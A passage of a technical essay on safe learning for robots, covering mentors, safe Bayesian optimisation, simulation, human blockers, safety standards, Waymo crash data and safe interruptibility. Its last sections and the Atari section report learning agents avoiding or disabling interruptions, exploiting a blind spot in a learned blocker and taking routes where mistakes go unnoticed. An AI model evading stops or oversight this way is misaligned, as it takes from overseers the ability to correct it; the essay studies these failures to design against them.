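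The theorem covers agents that must treat every computable environment as possible. A robot with some prior knowledge can rule out most of these environments, so the theorem does not imply that every learning robot will wreck itself. It also covers only agents with this particular guarantee. Cohen and colleagues point out that a *Bayesian* agent, which weighs each possible environment by its probability, may stop exploring.

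In one example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or it gives 0 forever. At the start, the agent assigns a probability of ¼ to the second action giving 1 immediately, and trying it once is worth 0.5875, more than the certain 0.5. If that attempt and another at step 100 both give 0, the probability that the action will never give a reward rises to 99%. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stays with the first action. It may miss a real improvement, but few owners would want a home robot that kept testing whether the cellar stairs had become safe.

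### Asking somebody who knows

Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent, Mentee, that never explores by itself. When it expects to learn a lot from exploring, it tends to hand control to a mentor, such as a person or a trusted existing controller. In the long run, the probability of a handover falls to 0 and Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor, which guarantees little if the mentor performs badly.

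Asking for help has a theoretical limit too. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved that, in general, an agent whose questions become ever rarer is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. They also found conditions that avoid this result. The mentor's policy has to be simple enough to learn, and advice has to carry over between similar situations:

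|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Here μ is the chance of getting through the current step without a catastrophe, x is the present situation, x′ is one the agent has already asked about, and π gives the mentor's action. L limits how quickly old advice becomes less safe as the situation changes. If L is 0.01 per centimetre, then using advice given when a box was 2 cm from its present position lowers the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by at most 2 percentage points. The agent asks the mentor when no earlier question was close enough to the present situation.

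The 2025 paper extended this result to cover earning reward as well as avoiding catastrophe. But the guarantee weakens quickly as more numbers are needed to describe a situation. With n numbers, the guaranteed limit on the agent's average shortfall against the mentor shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)) over T steps. Halving that limit takes 64 times as many steps when n is 2, and about 16,000 times as many when n is 6. A humanoid has dozens of joint positions and speeds, so the theorem proves that safe learning is possible in principle but doesn't help in planning a training schedule.

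### Growing outward from a safe setting

Engineers often know at least one safe way to run a machine, such as slowly. *Safe Bayesian optimisation* starts there and tries settings nearby. A setting is a short list of numbers in the controller, for example how stiffly an arm holds to its path. After each trial, the program measures the safety margin, such as the smallest distance to the shelf, and uses a Gaussian process to estimate the margin at other settings. It then calculates a cautious estimate for each setting a:

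l(a) = μ(a) − √β σ(a)

In this formula μ is the best estimate of the margin, σ its uncertainty, and β a number that sets the degree of caution. The program may try a new setting a′ if some setting a that it already counts as safe satisfies

l(a) − L‖a − a′‖ ≥ 0

where L is the most the margin can change per unit of the setting.

Suppose the box arm runs at a stiffness of 0.6 and comes within 6 cm of the shelf. With an uncertainty of 0.5 cm and √β = 2, the cautious estimate is 5 cm. If L is 50 cm per unit, the program may try any stiffness from 0.5 to 0.7. If the cautious estimate at 0.7 turns out to be 4 cm, the upper limit rises to 0.78. The steps get shorter as the arm gets closer to the shelf. The program tests the permitted setting it is least certain about, considering only those that might be the best or might enlarge the safe region.

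The standard version of this method, SafeOpt, can never cross a band of unsafe settings to reach better ones on the other side. Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, proposed trying settings beyond the band and interrupting the trial in time. Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2022), in *GoSafeOpt*, made this practical for robots with more variables. Every state the robot passes through on a safe run is one from which that run's setting is known to work, so the program stores the pair as a fallback. During a risky trial, it keeps checking that at least one stored pair satisfies

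l(a_s) ≥ L_x(‖x − x_s‖ + Ξ)

Here x is the robot's current state, x_s is the stored state and a_s is the setting stored with it. L_x is the most the margin can change per unit of distance between states, and Ξ is the farthest the robot can move between two measurements. If no stored pair is close enough, the program switches to the fallback with the largest margin.

Sukhija and colleagues first tested their method in 20 simulated searches of 200 trials each, in which an arm had to reach a target. On average 99.9% of the trials were safe, so about four of the 4,000 were unsafe. SafeOpt had no unsafe trials, but it hardly improved on its starting point. On a path-following task, neither method had an unsafe trial, while a method that only discourages unsafe settings averaged more than 15.

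The team then tuned a real arm that had to follow a path beside a wall. The program adjusted the arm's stiffness in three directions, starting at 60% of the manufacturer's values. In three searches of 50 trials each, the arm never broke its distance limit. The program settled on 120% of the manufacturer's values in two directions, and the arm followed the path more accurately than it did with the manufacturer's controller. This is a good result, but the problem was small, with only three numbers to adjust, and a neural network policy has far more. The number of trials also limits what the result shows. If one trial in 100 were unsafe, 150 trials would still pass without a violation about 22% of the time.

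The guarantee also depends on values that someone must supply. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) object that, as far as they know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt-type methods lost the guarantee by replacing the justified β with a convenient constant, usually 2. A justified β requires an upper limit on a *norm*, a measure of how irregular the unknown safety function is, and engineers have no reliable way to derive that limit from what they know about a machine. In simulation, a wrong limit led to significant safety violations. Fiedler and colleagues propose relying only on L and a maximum measurement error, which engineers can often work out from physics.

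In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues instead estimate the norm from data and test their method on a real inverted pendulum. Their guarantee is statistical, so the estimate can still be wrong.

Sukhija and colleagues concede that the assumptions are "hard to verify" in practice. They used a simulator to choose plausible values and refined some of them in careful trials on the real arm. The robot also needs a safe setting to start from. In *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025), this was the controller supplied by the arm's manufacturer. The home robot's manufacturer could similarly provide a slow, cautious gait, but that gait would be a safe start only on floors like those where it had been tested.

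### Failures in simulation

Nobody knows the exact friction, masses and motor strengths of a real robot, so engineers who train a policy in simulation vary these values at random, a technique called *domain randomisation*. A policy that works across the whole range should also work on the real machine, if the machine falls within that range. If the range is too wide, the policy may become overcautious.

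Hu and colleagues' small humanoid learned to walk in 1,000 simulated worlds with different physics before it practised on ropes held by a robot arm. One network condensed each world's physical values into a short code, which the policy used as an input to adapt its gait. Nobody knew the right code for the real world, so the team searched for a single code that worked reasonably well in all 1,000 worlds, and then let the real robot adjust the code while the policy stayed fixed. When they let real practice change a whole policy instead, its performance improved at first and then collapsed.

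Training in 1,000 simulated worlds still left a gap between simulation and reality. On a treadmill at 0.15 m/s, the policy straight from simulation pulled on the supporting arm with a vertical force of 3.7 N, about 11% of the robot's weight. After real-world practice, this fell to 1.0 N, about 3%. Hu and colleagues point out that four-legged robots can start real-world practice more safely because they are naturally stable, whereas any initial weakness in a humanoid's policy can make it fall.

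The team had to reduce the arm's support during training. When the arm held the robot high throughout, the reward rose quickly but collapsed when the team lowered the arm for the test, because the robot had learned to walk with that support.

Zhou, Oguz and colleagues (2020), in *A General Framework to Increase Safety of Learning Algorithms for Dynamical Systems*, warn that a policy moved from simulation to reality is not guaranteed to be safe, and is likely to be risky early in real practice. They add a fallback controller that takes over at the edge of an estimated safe region. They first estimate this region from a simplified model, then correct it using the controller's real successes and failures. This approach accepts some failures, as does a limit on average cost.

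People are the hardest thing to simulate. A virtual toddler, for example, will do only what its programmers thought of. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, consider accurate simulation of humans infeasible for many tasks, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people.

### Demonstrations

A demonstration greatly reduces the number of movements a robot has to try. If each of a hand's 16 joints can bend, straighten or stay still, there are about 43 million combinations for a single step, and nearly all are useless or harmful. A recording of a person doing the job shows the robot one that works.

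Demonstrations can also protect against dangers that nobody has noticed. Cohen and colleagues observe that a human mentor may never carry out some very dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar. A robot that copies the mentor would never carry it out either. But if the mentor were instead supervising the robot with a stop button, and the robot began that sequence, the mentor might not recognise the danger and could fail to stop it.

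Imitating a human keeps a robot safe only while it stays close to what it saw. Saunders and colleagues warn that any deviation from the human's behavior can be unsafe, and that later reinforcement learning can bring dangerous actions back. But imitation alone often does not make a robot good enough. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared pure imitation with HIL-SERL, a system that adds reinforcement learning, on real robots, using the same amount of human demonstrations and corrections for each. The success rate of pure imitation fluctuated and did not reliably improve, while that of HIL-SERL rose to 100% on the tasks the comparison followed in detail.

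### A person who blocks bad actions

The other way to use human knowledge is to let the robot choose its actions and have a person stop the bad ones. Saunders and colleagues tested this in 2017 on three Atari video games, in which they defined certain outcomes as catastrophic, such as the paddle going near the bottom of the screen in Pong. For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game, replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one and gave the program a penalty. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and permanently replaced the person.

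In Pong and Space Invaders, the program learned to play well without a catastrophe. In Road Runner, where a bird has to escape a coyote, the Blocker cut the death rate from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. An earlier version of the Blocker had failed after 16 million frames. The program could score more points by dying at the right moment and replaying an easy level, and it found a corner of the screen where the Blocker did not detect the danger. The team spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data, which reduced deaths by a factor of 20.

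Penalizing catastrophic actions without blocking them worked less well, and programs trained this way kept causing catastrophes at a low rate in all three games. In Pong, this happened because the program forgot what it had learned. Once it avoided the forbidden zone, it got no new examples of being penalized for entering, and its probability of trying a catastrophic action swung between one in a billion and 30%.

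The main obstacle was labour. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person has to watch as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time needed to judge one observation, ρ the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and N the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples.

| Case | t | ρ | N | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, untrained program | 0.8 s | 166 | 120 | 4.4 hours |
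| Pong, program that already avoids most catastrophes | 0.8 s | 100,000 | 120 | About 110 days |

A safer learner takes longer to supervise because it provides fewer examples of danger. The team estimated that supervision would take at least a year for Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many ledges to fall from. They also used only catastrophes that a person could avert at the last moment. Once a humanoid has begun to fall, it may already be too late for a person to intervene.

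One remedy they proposed was faster learning, and robots now learn some jobs in minutes. *Res-HIL* (2026) starts from a pretrained policy and learns a correction to it while a person steps in. After 10 minutes of practice, it succeeded in 100% of attempts at an easy peg-in-hole task and 92% at a task with a cable. In the same time, HIL-SERL reached 90%, 30% and 10% on three insertion tasks and 0% on both cable tasks, which it did not solve even with longer training. The pretrained policy can't fully explain the difference, because a simpler version of Res-HIL achieved little or no success in those 10 minutes.

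Human supervision is also decreasing. In *UniIntervene* (2026), the predecessor of *UniIntervene++*, a learned program shared the supervision. On five tasks with a real arm, people intervened 57% less than with HIL-SERL, and average success was 8.6% higher. Each task had only 20 test attempts, so the outcome of one attempt changes that task's success rate by 5 percentage points. Liu et al. went further and replaced the person's corrections with automatic ones.

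These success rates don't measure harm. In HIL-SERL, the share of steps with a human correction fell to 0%, but people may step in for reasons other than danger. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people experienced in steering robots supervised a simulated robot as it learned three tasks, and they tended to take over when its progress stalled. Their action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. Few interventions may therefore mean only that the robot no longer gets stuck. Supervisors of a real robot might behave differently, because a simulated one can't hurt anyone. Even so, engineers who want to use interventions as evidence about danger would have to record the reason for each one.

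### What has to be known at the start

Each method needs some knowledge that the robot can't safely learn by trial and error. A physical safeguard can supply part of that knowledge, or reduce the harm if the knowledge is wrong.

| Method | What somebody has to know first | What a physical safeguard can add |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a mentor | Who acts safely, and which situations are similar | A fence, so that a question not asked costs a box and not a hand |
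| Safe Bayesian optimisation | One safe setting, and how quickly the margin can change | A mechanical stop in front of the wall, in case the assumed L is too low |
| Simulation | A range of physics that includes the real robot | Ropes or a crane to catch the robot outside that range |
| Demonstrations | How to do the job safely | A weak arm, for when the robot departs from the recording |
| Human intervention | What danger looks like, early enough to act | A speed limit, which gives the person more time |

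Software outside the policy can do a similar job. In *USER* (2026), a controller makes a learning arm behave like a spring with a damper, so it gives way in a collision instead of pushing on toward its target. The policy sends a new target 10 times a second, and the controller adjusts the arm 1,000 times a second. The controller protects the hardware while the robot explores, as long as it and its sensors work.

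Physical safeguards are most useful here because they can make mistakes recoverable, as learning theory usually assumes. In Cohen and colleagues' terms, a fence makes injury to a bystander inaccessible from the first trial. This would be a form of incapacitation for most machines, but not for the box arm, which has no work to do outside its fence. A stair gate would protect the home robot from the cellar stairs in the same way, but the robot could then never carry a box down them. A gate can't keep the residents out of reach of a robot that works among them, so the robot needs to have learned how to move around people before it arrives.

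## Can learned safety be shown reliable enough?

Before a robot works among people, someone has to show that its protections are reliable enough. Industry rates each *safety function*, such as stopping the arm when a gate opens, on a scale based on how often the function may fail dangerously. A gate switch fails dangerously if it no longer stops the arm, and safely if it stops the arm for no reason.

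### What the levels mean

Machine builders mostly use the *performance levels* of the standard ISO 13849, which run from a to e. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, uses *safety integrity levels* (SIL) from 1 to 4. For functions that are needed no more than once a year, it counts how often the function fails when needed instead of failures per hour.

| Dangerous failures per hour | Performance level | SIL | Misses per demand, for rarely used functions |
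|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | b or c | 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | d | 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | e | 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |

The 2011 edition of the robot standard required level d by default. At one failure in a million hours, a robot running continuously would lose its protective stop about once in 114 years. In a fleet of 100,000 such robots, such a failure would happen about every ten hours. Most of these failures would hurt nobody, because a failed gate switch matters only if someone opens the gate before a technician finds the fault.

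The standards base a level on both the failure rate and evidence about how engineers specified, reviewed and tested the function. They require this evidence because many failures come from design mistakes rather than worn parts. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469), a technical report, calls these *systematic failures*. They have a definite cause, which only a change to the design, the manufacturing or the procedures can remove. India adopted the report unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

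### A relay circuit and a neural network

Suppose two relays sit one after the other in the arm's power line, so that either can stop the arm. An engineer can list the ways a relay can fail. If the coil burns out or a wire comes loose, the contact opens and the arm stops, which is safe. If the contact welds shut or the spring breaks, that relay can no longer cut the power.

Let each relay fail dangerously once in 100,000 hours (λ = 10⁻⁵ per hour), and let the controller test both every T = 24 hours. The arm loses its protection when one relay fails while a fault in the other is still undiscovered, which happens at a rate of about

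λ²T = 10⁻¹⁰ × 24 = 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

Some causes, such as a power surge, can weld both contacts at once. If these shared causes account for 2% of each relay's failures, they add 0.02 × 10⁻⁵ = 2 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. They make up nearly all of the total, which is about one failure in five million hours and within level d.

Nobody can make such a list for a neural network. TR 5469 explains that the training data take the place of a specification, so engineers have no separate statements to check one by one. In ordinary safety software, engineers try to give each hazard its own protection and verify each one separately. In a neural network, training examples added for one hazard can change how the network handles the others. If engineers retrain a safety filter to be more careful near stairs, they also have to check that it hasn't become less careful near children.

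Worn or faulty hardware is a smaller problem, since deep networks are fairly insensitive to random errors such as a flipped bit in memory. The main problem is systematic errors. A frozen network that misjudges a certain image will misjudge it every time, in every robot that runs the same version. The number of these errors per hour depends on how often the image occurs, so the same filter could meet level d in one house and fail every day in another that has a glass door.

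A second network helps only to the extent that its mistakes differ from those of the first. If each network misses one danger in 1,000 and 30% of the misses are the same, the two together still miss about three in 10,000. That is roughly three times better than one network alone, whereas fully independent mistakes would make it 1,000 times better. TR 5469 suggests using different teams, training data, labelling rules and sensors to keep the overlap small.

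### Three million hours

The alternative to analysing the network is to run it and count failures. If dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, the test has to run until that chance falls to 5%:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3/λ

For a rate of one in a million per hour, T is about three million hours. One robot would need 342 years to complete the test, and a fleet of 1,000 would need 125 days of continuous operation, or about four years if each robot worked two hours a day. Failures during the test increase the required test time.

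| Dangerous failures seen | Hours needed | 1,000 robots running non-stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 125 days |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 198 days |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 262 days |

Even three million hours without a dangerous failure would support only the weaker end of level d. If the 65,000 hours that Agility Robotics has reported for its humanoids included no dangerous failures, they would support a limit of about one failure in 22,000 hours, and those robots worked behind barriers. The hours also have to include situations in which the safety function has to act, because three million hours without encountering a person would not show that a filter protects people.

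An update to the policy may restart the count of operating hours, because the earlier hours were collected under the old policy. With weekly updates, 1,000 robots collect at most 168,000 hours on each version, enough to show a rate below one in 56,000 hours. Collecting three million hours in a week would take almost 18,000 robots. TR 5469 warns that continuous improvement undermines verification, since the system's behavior gradually moves away from what engineers tested. The count can continue if the safety function is separate from the policy and stays frozen, and if the new policy doesn't put it in situations it has never faced.

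Simulation can produce a million hours of testing overnight, but the failure rate calculated from those hours is the rate in the simulator. TR 5469 recommends using physical tests to check the simulator, and simulation to cover more situations than physical tests can. Engineers can also include rare, serious events more often than they really occur, so that uneventful operation does not take up most of the test. Any failure rate they calculate still assumes that the test conditions are similar enough to those in use.

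### Does 99% detection amount to SIL 2?

Sun and colleagues explicitly made such a claim for PRISM, their learned monitor that predicts whether a humanoid can stop safely. They wrote that detecting and acting on hazards with more than 99% reliability "fundamentally satisfies the stringent risk-reduction requirements of SIL 2".

One miss in 100 is the edge of the SIL 2 band for rarely used functions. The monitor's best result, 99.4%, is about one miss in 160, just inside the band. But only one of the six settings in that test exceeded 99%, and the paper's other results fall outside the band.

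| Test of the monitor | Missed unstoppable states | Matching band for rarely used functions |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, most cautious setting | 0.6% | SIL 2 |
| Simulation, next setting | 1.6% | SIL 1 |
| States recorded on the real robot | 5.9% | SIL 1 |
| Simulation with more friction | 25.3% | None |

The band for rarely used functions also doesn't apply, because the robot's risk of a bad stop rose whenever it picked up or put down an object, which a working robot does many times a day. If the monitor had to catch one such danger an hour and missed 0.6% of them, it would fail about 6,000 times as often as SIL 2 allows.

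A more generous calculation counts a miss only if somebody triggers a stop at that moment. If 30% of moments are unstoppable, as in the team's simulations, and the robot avoids all the ones the monitor flags, it spends about 0.19% of its time in dangerous states that the monitor missed. With one emergency stop a month, that gives 2.5 bad stops per million hours, which is still above the limit. With one a year, the rate would be low enough. However, at this setting the robot would also have to avoid the 38% of safe moments that the monitor flags by mistake.

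Both calculations accept the 99.4% as given, but it describes only the monitor's predictions on one task in one simulated room. A SIL rating applies to the whole chain, from the sensors through the computer to the controller that carries out the stop. It also requires evidence about design and process that a detection score doesn't provide. The result therefore does not establish SIL 2, though the monitor may still be useful as a warning.

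### What European law will require

European Union law does not rule out learned safety functions. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, lists safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems built in, among its highest-risk products. The regulation will apply from 20 January 2027 and replace the Machinery Directive of 2006, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a summary by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows European workplace safety.

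Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but an independent body must assess the highest-risk group, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. A learned system falls in this group only if it performs a safety function. If the box-moving arm learns behind a fence with an ordinary gate switch, its policy does not need independent assessment, whereas a home robot that relied on a learned filter to protect people would need it. The regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving", so whether the group includes a network that engineers trained once and then froze is open to argument.

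Several of the detailed requirements apply directly to robots that learn:

- The manufacturer's risk assessment has to include hazards from the way the robot's behavior is meant to change after sale, as far as they are foreseeable.
- The robot may not change the limits of its safety functions in a way that could be dangerous, even while it is learning.
- It has to stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.
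- Its safety software has to record data about its decisions, which the manufacturer keeps for a year, and a log of software versions for five years.

A fence or a joint limit clearly defines the box arm's movement space. The home robot's space might be every room and its task might be "tidying up", in which case the first requirement restricts very little. The second requirement makes it hard to let a safety critic keep learning in use, because someone would have to know that each change is harmless before the robot adopts it.

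The home robot may also be exempt from the regulation, which excludes household appliances that already fall under European rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. A humanoid with Wi-Fi is radio equipment, so its exemption depends largely on whether the authorities regard it as a household appliance.

In July 2026 the European Union amended the Machinery Regulation to prevent overlap with the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. The AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The January 2027 date has not changed. EUROGIP notes that the regulation has no harmonised standards for AI yet, although manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act in the meantime. For up to 18 months, independent bodies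 may therefore have to judge learned safety components against general legal requirements, without a standard specific to those components.

The regulation's grounds for placing a dangerous product in the highest-risk group include a lack of standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. If engineers agree on a way to test learned safety functions, the Commission can move those functions to a less strict category.

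### Where a robot may go on learning

TR 5469 sorts uses of AI by how close they are to the safety function, and permits continued learning in only one case. The examples in this table are illustrative.

| Place of the AI | Example | Learning in use |
|---|---|---|
| Makes decisions in the safety function | A learned filter that people's safety depends on | No |
| Supports it, for instance with diagnosis | A network that notices a dirty scanner | No |
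| Helps engineers develop it | A program that searches for a barrier function | No |
| Outside it, but with an indirect effect | A policy that often triggers the protective stop | No |
| Outside it and well separated | A policy for an arm in a closed cell | Possible |

As the fourth row shows, a policy can make a protective stop fail more often without changing it, by triggering it more often. If the stop fails once in 1,000 demands, a policy that triggers it once a year causes about one failure in 1,000 years, or nine million hours. A policy that triggers it ten times a day causes one every 100 days. Control theorists like to let the policy ignore danger and rely on a filter for safety, which gives an imperfect filter far more chances to fail.

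The same row includes AI that reduces risk further when the other protections are already sufficient. A manufacturer could add a learned filter in this role and show only that it does no harm, which is much easier than showing that it fails less than once in a million hours. This works for the arm in its cell, but the home robot needs the filter because its other protections are often not sufficient.

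The technical report also sorts AI into classes by whether engineers know how to verify it. Existing standards are enough for Class I. For Class II they leave gaps that extra methods can close, and for Class III nobody knows a sufficient method. Deep networks usually belong in Class II or III. A home robot's manufacturer would have to argue for Class II, for example by showing that the training and test data cover every hazard in the risk assessment. That argument would not cover hazards the assessment missed.

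TR 5469 gives engineers information but sets no requirements, which its planned successor, TS 22440, will do. *Artificial intelligence*, a project listing from the German standards body DIN, describes a first part with requirements for AI inside safety functions, for conventional safety functions that protect people from AI, and for AI as a design tool. The third part will give examples. Its ISO/IEC listing, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, shows a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

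### A simple monitor around a learned controller

Engineers can avoid much of the testing by leaving the network outside the safety function and surrounding it with something they can verify. If a learned controller proposes a dangerous action once in 100 hours, and a simple monitor misses one in 10,000 of those proposals, the system lets one dangerous action through in a million hours. Engineers can derive the monitor's miss rate from its parts, as with the relays. To show that the controller proposes a dangerous action less than once in 100 hours, they need only about 300 hours of testing without such a proposal.

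This also makes updates practical. A fleet of 1,000 robots accumulates 300 hours of operation in 18 minutes, so a company could check every new policy before relying on it. The check is necessary because a policy that proposed a dangerous action once an hour would raise the combined rate a hundredfold.

TR 5469 describes several such designs. One switches to a conventional backup controller when it detects trouble. Another, sometimes called a *safety cage*, restricts the network's commands to a permitted range. A fixed range can be so tight that the robot just follows the limiter and gains nothing from the network. Fixed ranges also work poorly for machines that take time to respond, and TR 5469 points to barrier functions for these. A monitor that checks the network's inputs for unfamiliar situations is harder to build, because with many sensor values, simple boundaries seldom reveal the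 gaps in the training data.

The arithmetic holds only if the monitor can recognise the danger. Speed, force and joint position are easy to monitor with simple electronics, and a certified scanner can detect a leg. But the monitor would need a camera and its own neural network to recognise a toddler's hand on a table edge or an open cup above a laptop. A walking robot's safe response also often depends on a learned balance controller. In the home, the safety function may therefore again depend on learning for both detection and response.

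### What Waymo's record shows

Driverless cars are the best evidence that people can establish the safety of a system with large learned parts without analysing every part. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been. Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* that the analysis covers 271 million miles without a human driver and that the difference was greater for pedestrians and cyclists.

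These figures imply about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,026. Random variation in a count of 185 would move the reduction only between about 79% and 85%, so chance can't explain the reduction. The choice of comparison could matter more, since human drivers also drive on other roads and do not report every crash. Waymo did this analysis itself, but an independent one by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reached a similar conclusion. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for people, over roughly 50 million miles. An average can hide worse results in some places, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin.

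The result compares the cars with human drivers and is not a SIL rating. At an assumed average of 15 mph, 271 million miles take about 18 million hours, so the cars were in an injury crash about once in 100,000 hours. That rate is ten times the SIL 2 limit, but the two are not directly comparable, because the crash rate includes crashes that other drivers caused, while the limit applies to failures of a single safety function, most of which injure nobody.

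Waymo's software changed during those miles, so the total does not describe any one version. The fleet's size partly makes up for this. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo adds 50 million miles a quarter. At the past crash rate, about 34 injury crashes would be expected over that distance, so Waymo would notice within a quarter if an update doubled the number.

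An injury count would not necessarily reveal a rare mistake that had not yet hurt anyone. Suppose an update made self-driving cars misread a certain kind of freeway construction closure, and several drove into a closed lane. If the lane happened to be empty, the injury count would not change, although the next car might hit a road worker.

Such a mistake would be consistent with the 82% figure. Crash counts measure the cars' average performance in the conditions they usually meet, which don't include freeway closures. Since the cars share their software, a systematic failure could also send many of them into closures before anyone corrected it. Regulators therefore need reports of dangerous behavior as well as crash counts, because if a car drives into a closed lane without hitting anybody, the statistics count that distance as safe driving.

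### Why home robots are harder to count

A home robot's manufacturer would need a similar amount of exposure. If 10,000 robots each worked two hours a day, they would take about two and a half years to reach 18 million hours. If people steered the robots for part of that time, as they will at first with the 1X NEO, those hours would show little about how the robots behave on their own.

Waymo could also compare its cars with a known human crash rate, because police and insurers keep records of crashes and officials estimate how far people drive. Nobody records how many hours people spend carrying boxes through their homes or how often they knock over a child while doing it, and minor injuries such as bruised shins seldom reach official records. The robot's own cameras could document such accidents, but residents may not want a company to keep video of their homes.

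Roads are more alike than homes. Lane markings and traffic lights follow rules, and a company can map a city before it sends in driverless cars. Homes differ in their stairs, their furniture and their residents' habits, and a robot spends most of its hours in one home. A thousand hours in one apartment provide much less evidence about other apartments than one hour in each of a thousand apartments. If one home in 500 has a feature that the robot misjudges, a trial in 100 homes has an 82% chance of including no such home, however long it runs.

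Waymo began testing with trained drivers behind the wheel who could take over. A humanoid on a staircase may need help faster than a supervisor can give it, and few families would accept an employee in the house for months. A manufacturer could start in factories or in homes without children, where mistakes would do less harm, but operating there would provide little evidence of how the robot responds when a two-year-old grabs its leg.

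## What stops and overrides teach the robot

A robot that learns by trial and error also learns from being stopped. A fence, a stop button or a filter changes which actions the robot completes and what reward it receives, which changes the data used to train its policy.

### When a stop counts as lost reward

Suppose the home robot earns 10 for delivering a box by a short route through the hallway and 7 for a long route around the back of the house. On half of the trips through the hallway, a resident presses the stop button and carries the box the rest of the way, so the robot earns nothing. Nobody ever stops it on the long route. If the program counts a stop as lost reward, it values the short route at

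0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

and the robot learns to take the long one. It would prefer the hallway only if residents stopped it there on fewer than 30% of trips.

Whether avoiding the hallway is a problem depends on why people press the stop button there. If a child often plays in the hallway, the robot has indirectly learned something useful. But if the robot handles boxes roughly everywhere and people only see it in the hallway, it has learned to take a route where nobody notices its mistakes. The stops end in both cases, so a resident can't tell which has happened by counting them.

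Deleting the stopped trips from the data is not a safe remedy. Orseau and Armstrong (2016) warn in *Safely Interruptible Agents* that this is likely to introduce a bias of its own. Suppose half of the hallway trips would end in a collision worth −20, and the residents stop exactly those. Every remaining trip earns 10, so the robot values the route at 10, although the route would average −5 if nobody stopped the robot.

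### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong start from a similar case. A warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so the robot learns to stay indoors. Orseau and Armstrong wanted a robot that neither avoids nor seeks such interruptions.

Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change of policy instead of an event in the robot's surroundings. At each step, the robot follows the mixture

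θI · π_INT + (1 − θI) · π

Here π is the learned policy and π_INT is the interruption policy, such as standing still or stepping back from a cliff. I is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the situation warrants an interruption, and θ is the probability that a warranted interruption takes effect. A policy is *safely interruptible* if, for any I and any π_INT, θ can rise toward 1 in a way that still lets π approach the behavior that would be best if nobody ever interrupted the robot again. The home robot should therefore keep preferring the hallway.

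Some learning methods already have this property. *Q-learning* and *Sarsa* are two standard methods that estimate Q(s, a), the future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step they move the estimate toward a target:

Q-learning: r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′)

In Q-learning, a′ is the best action available in the next state s′, while in Sarsa it is the action the robot actually takes there. Halfway along the hallway, the robot can continue, which is worth 10, or stop, which is worth 0. With γ = 1, the two methods value the hallway differently.

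| Method | Next action used in the target | Value of the hallway | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best one | 10 | Short |
| Sarsa | The one carried out, which is a forced stop half the time | 5 | Long |
| Safe Sarsa | One drawn from the learned policy | About 10 | Short |

Orseau and Armstrong correct this with Safe Sarsa. When somebody interrupts the robot, the program calculates the target using an action the learned policy would have chosen, rather than the forced one.

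In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues tested the difference in a simulated warehouse. The direct path led through a corridor where the robot had a 50% chance of being interrupted and held in place until the end of the run. A longer path led over a button that switched the interruptions off. The robot learned to use the button when trained with A2C, which, like Sarsa, learns from the behavior the robot actually follows, but not when trained with Rainbow, an extension of Q-learning.

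Rainbow's result depended on recording the action the robot carried out, rather than the one the policy had proposed, when an interruption replaced an action. If the home robot's program instead records every forced stop as "continue, reward 0", even Q-learning will value continuing at 5. Recovery RL, the method with a separate recovery policy, deliberately records the proposed action. That makes sense when interruptions reliably indicate danger, but people also stop robots for other reasons.

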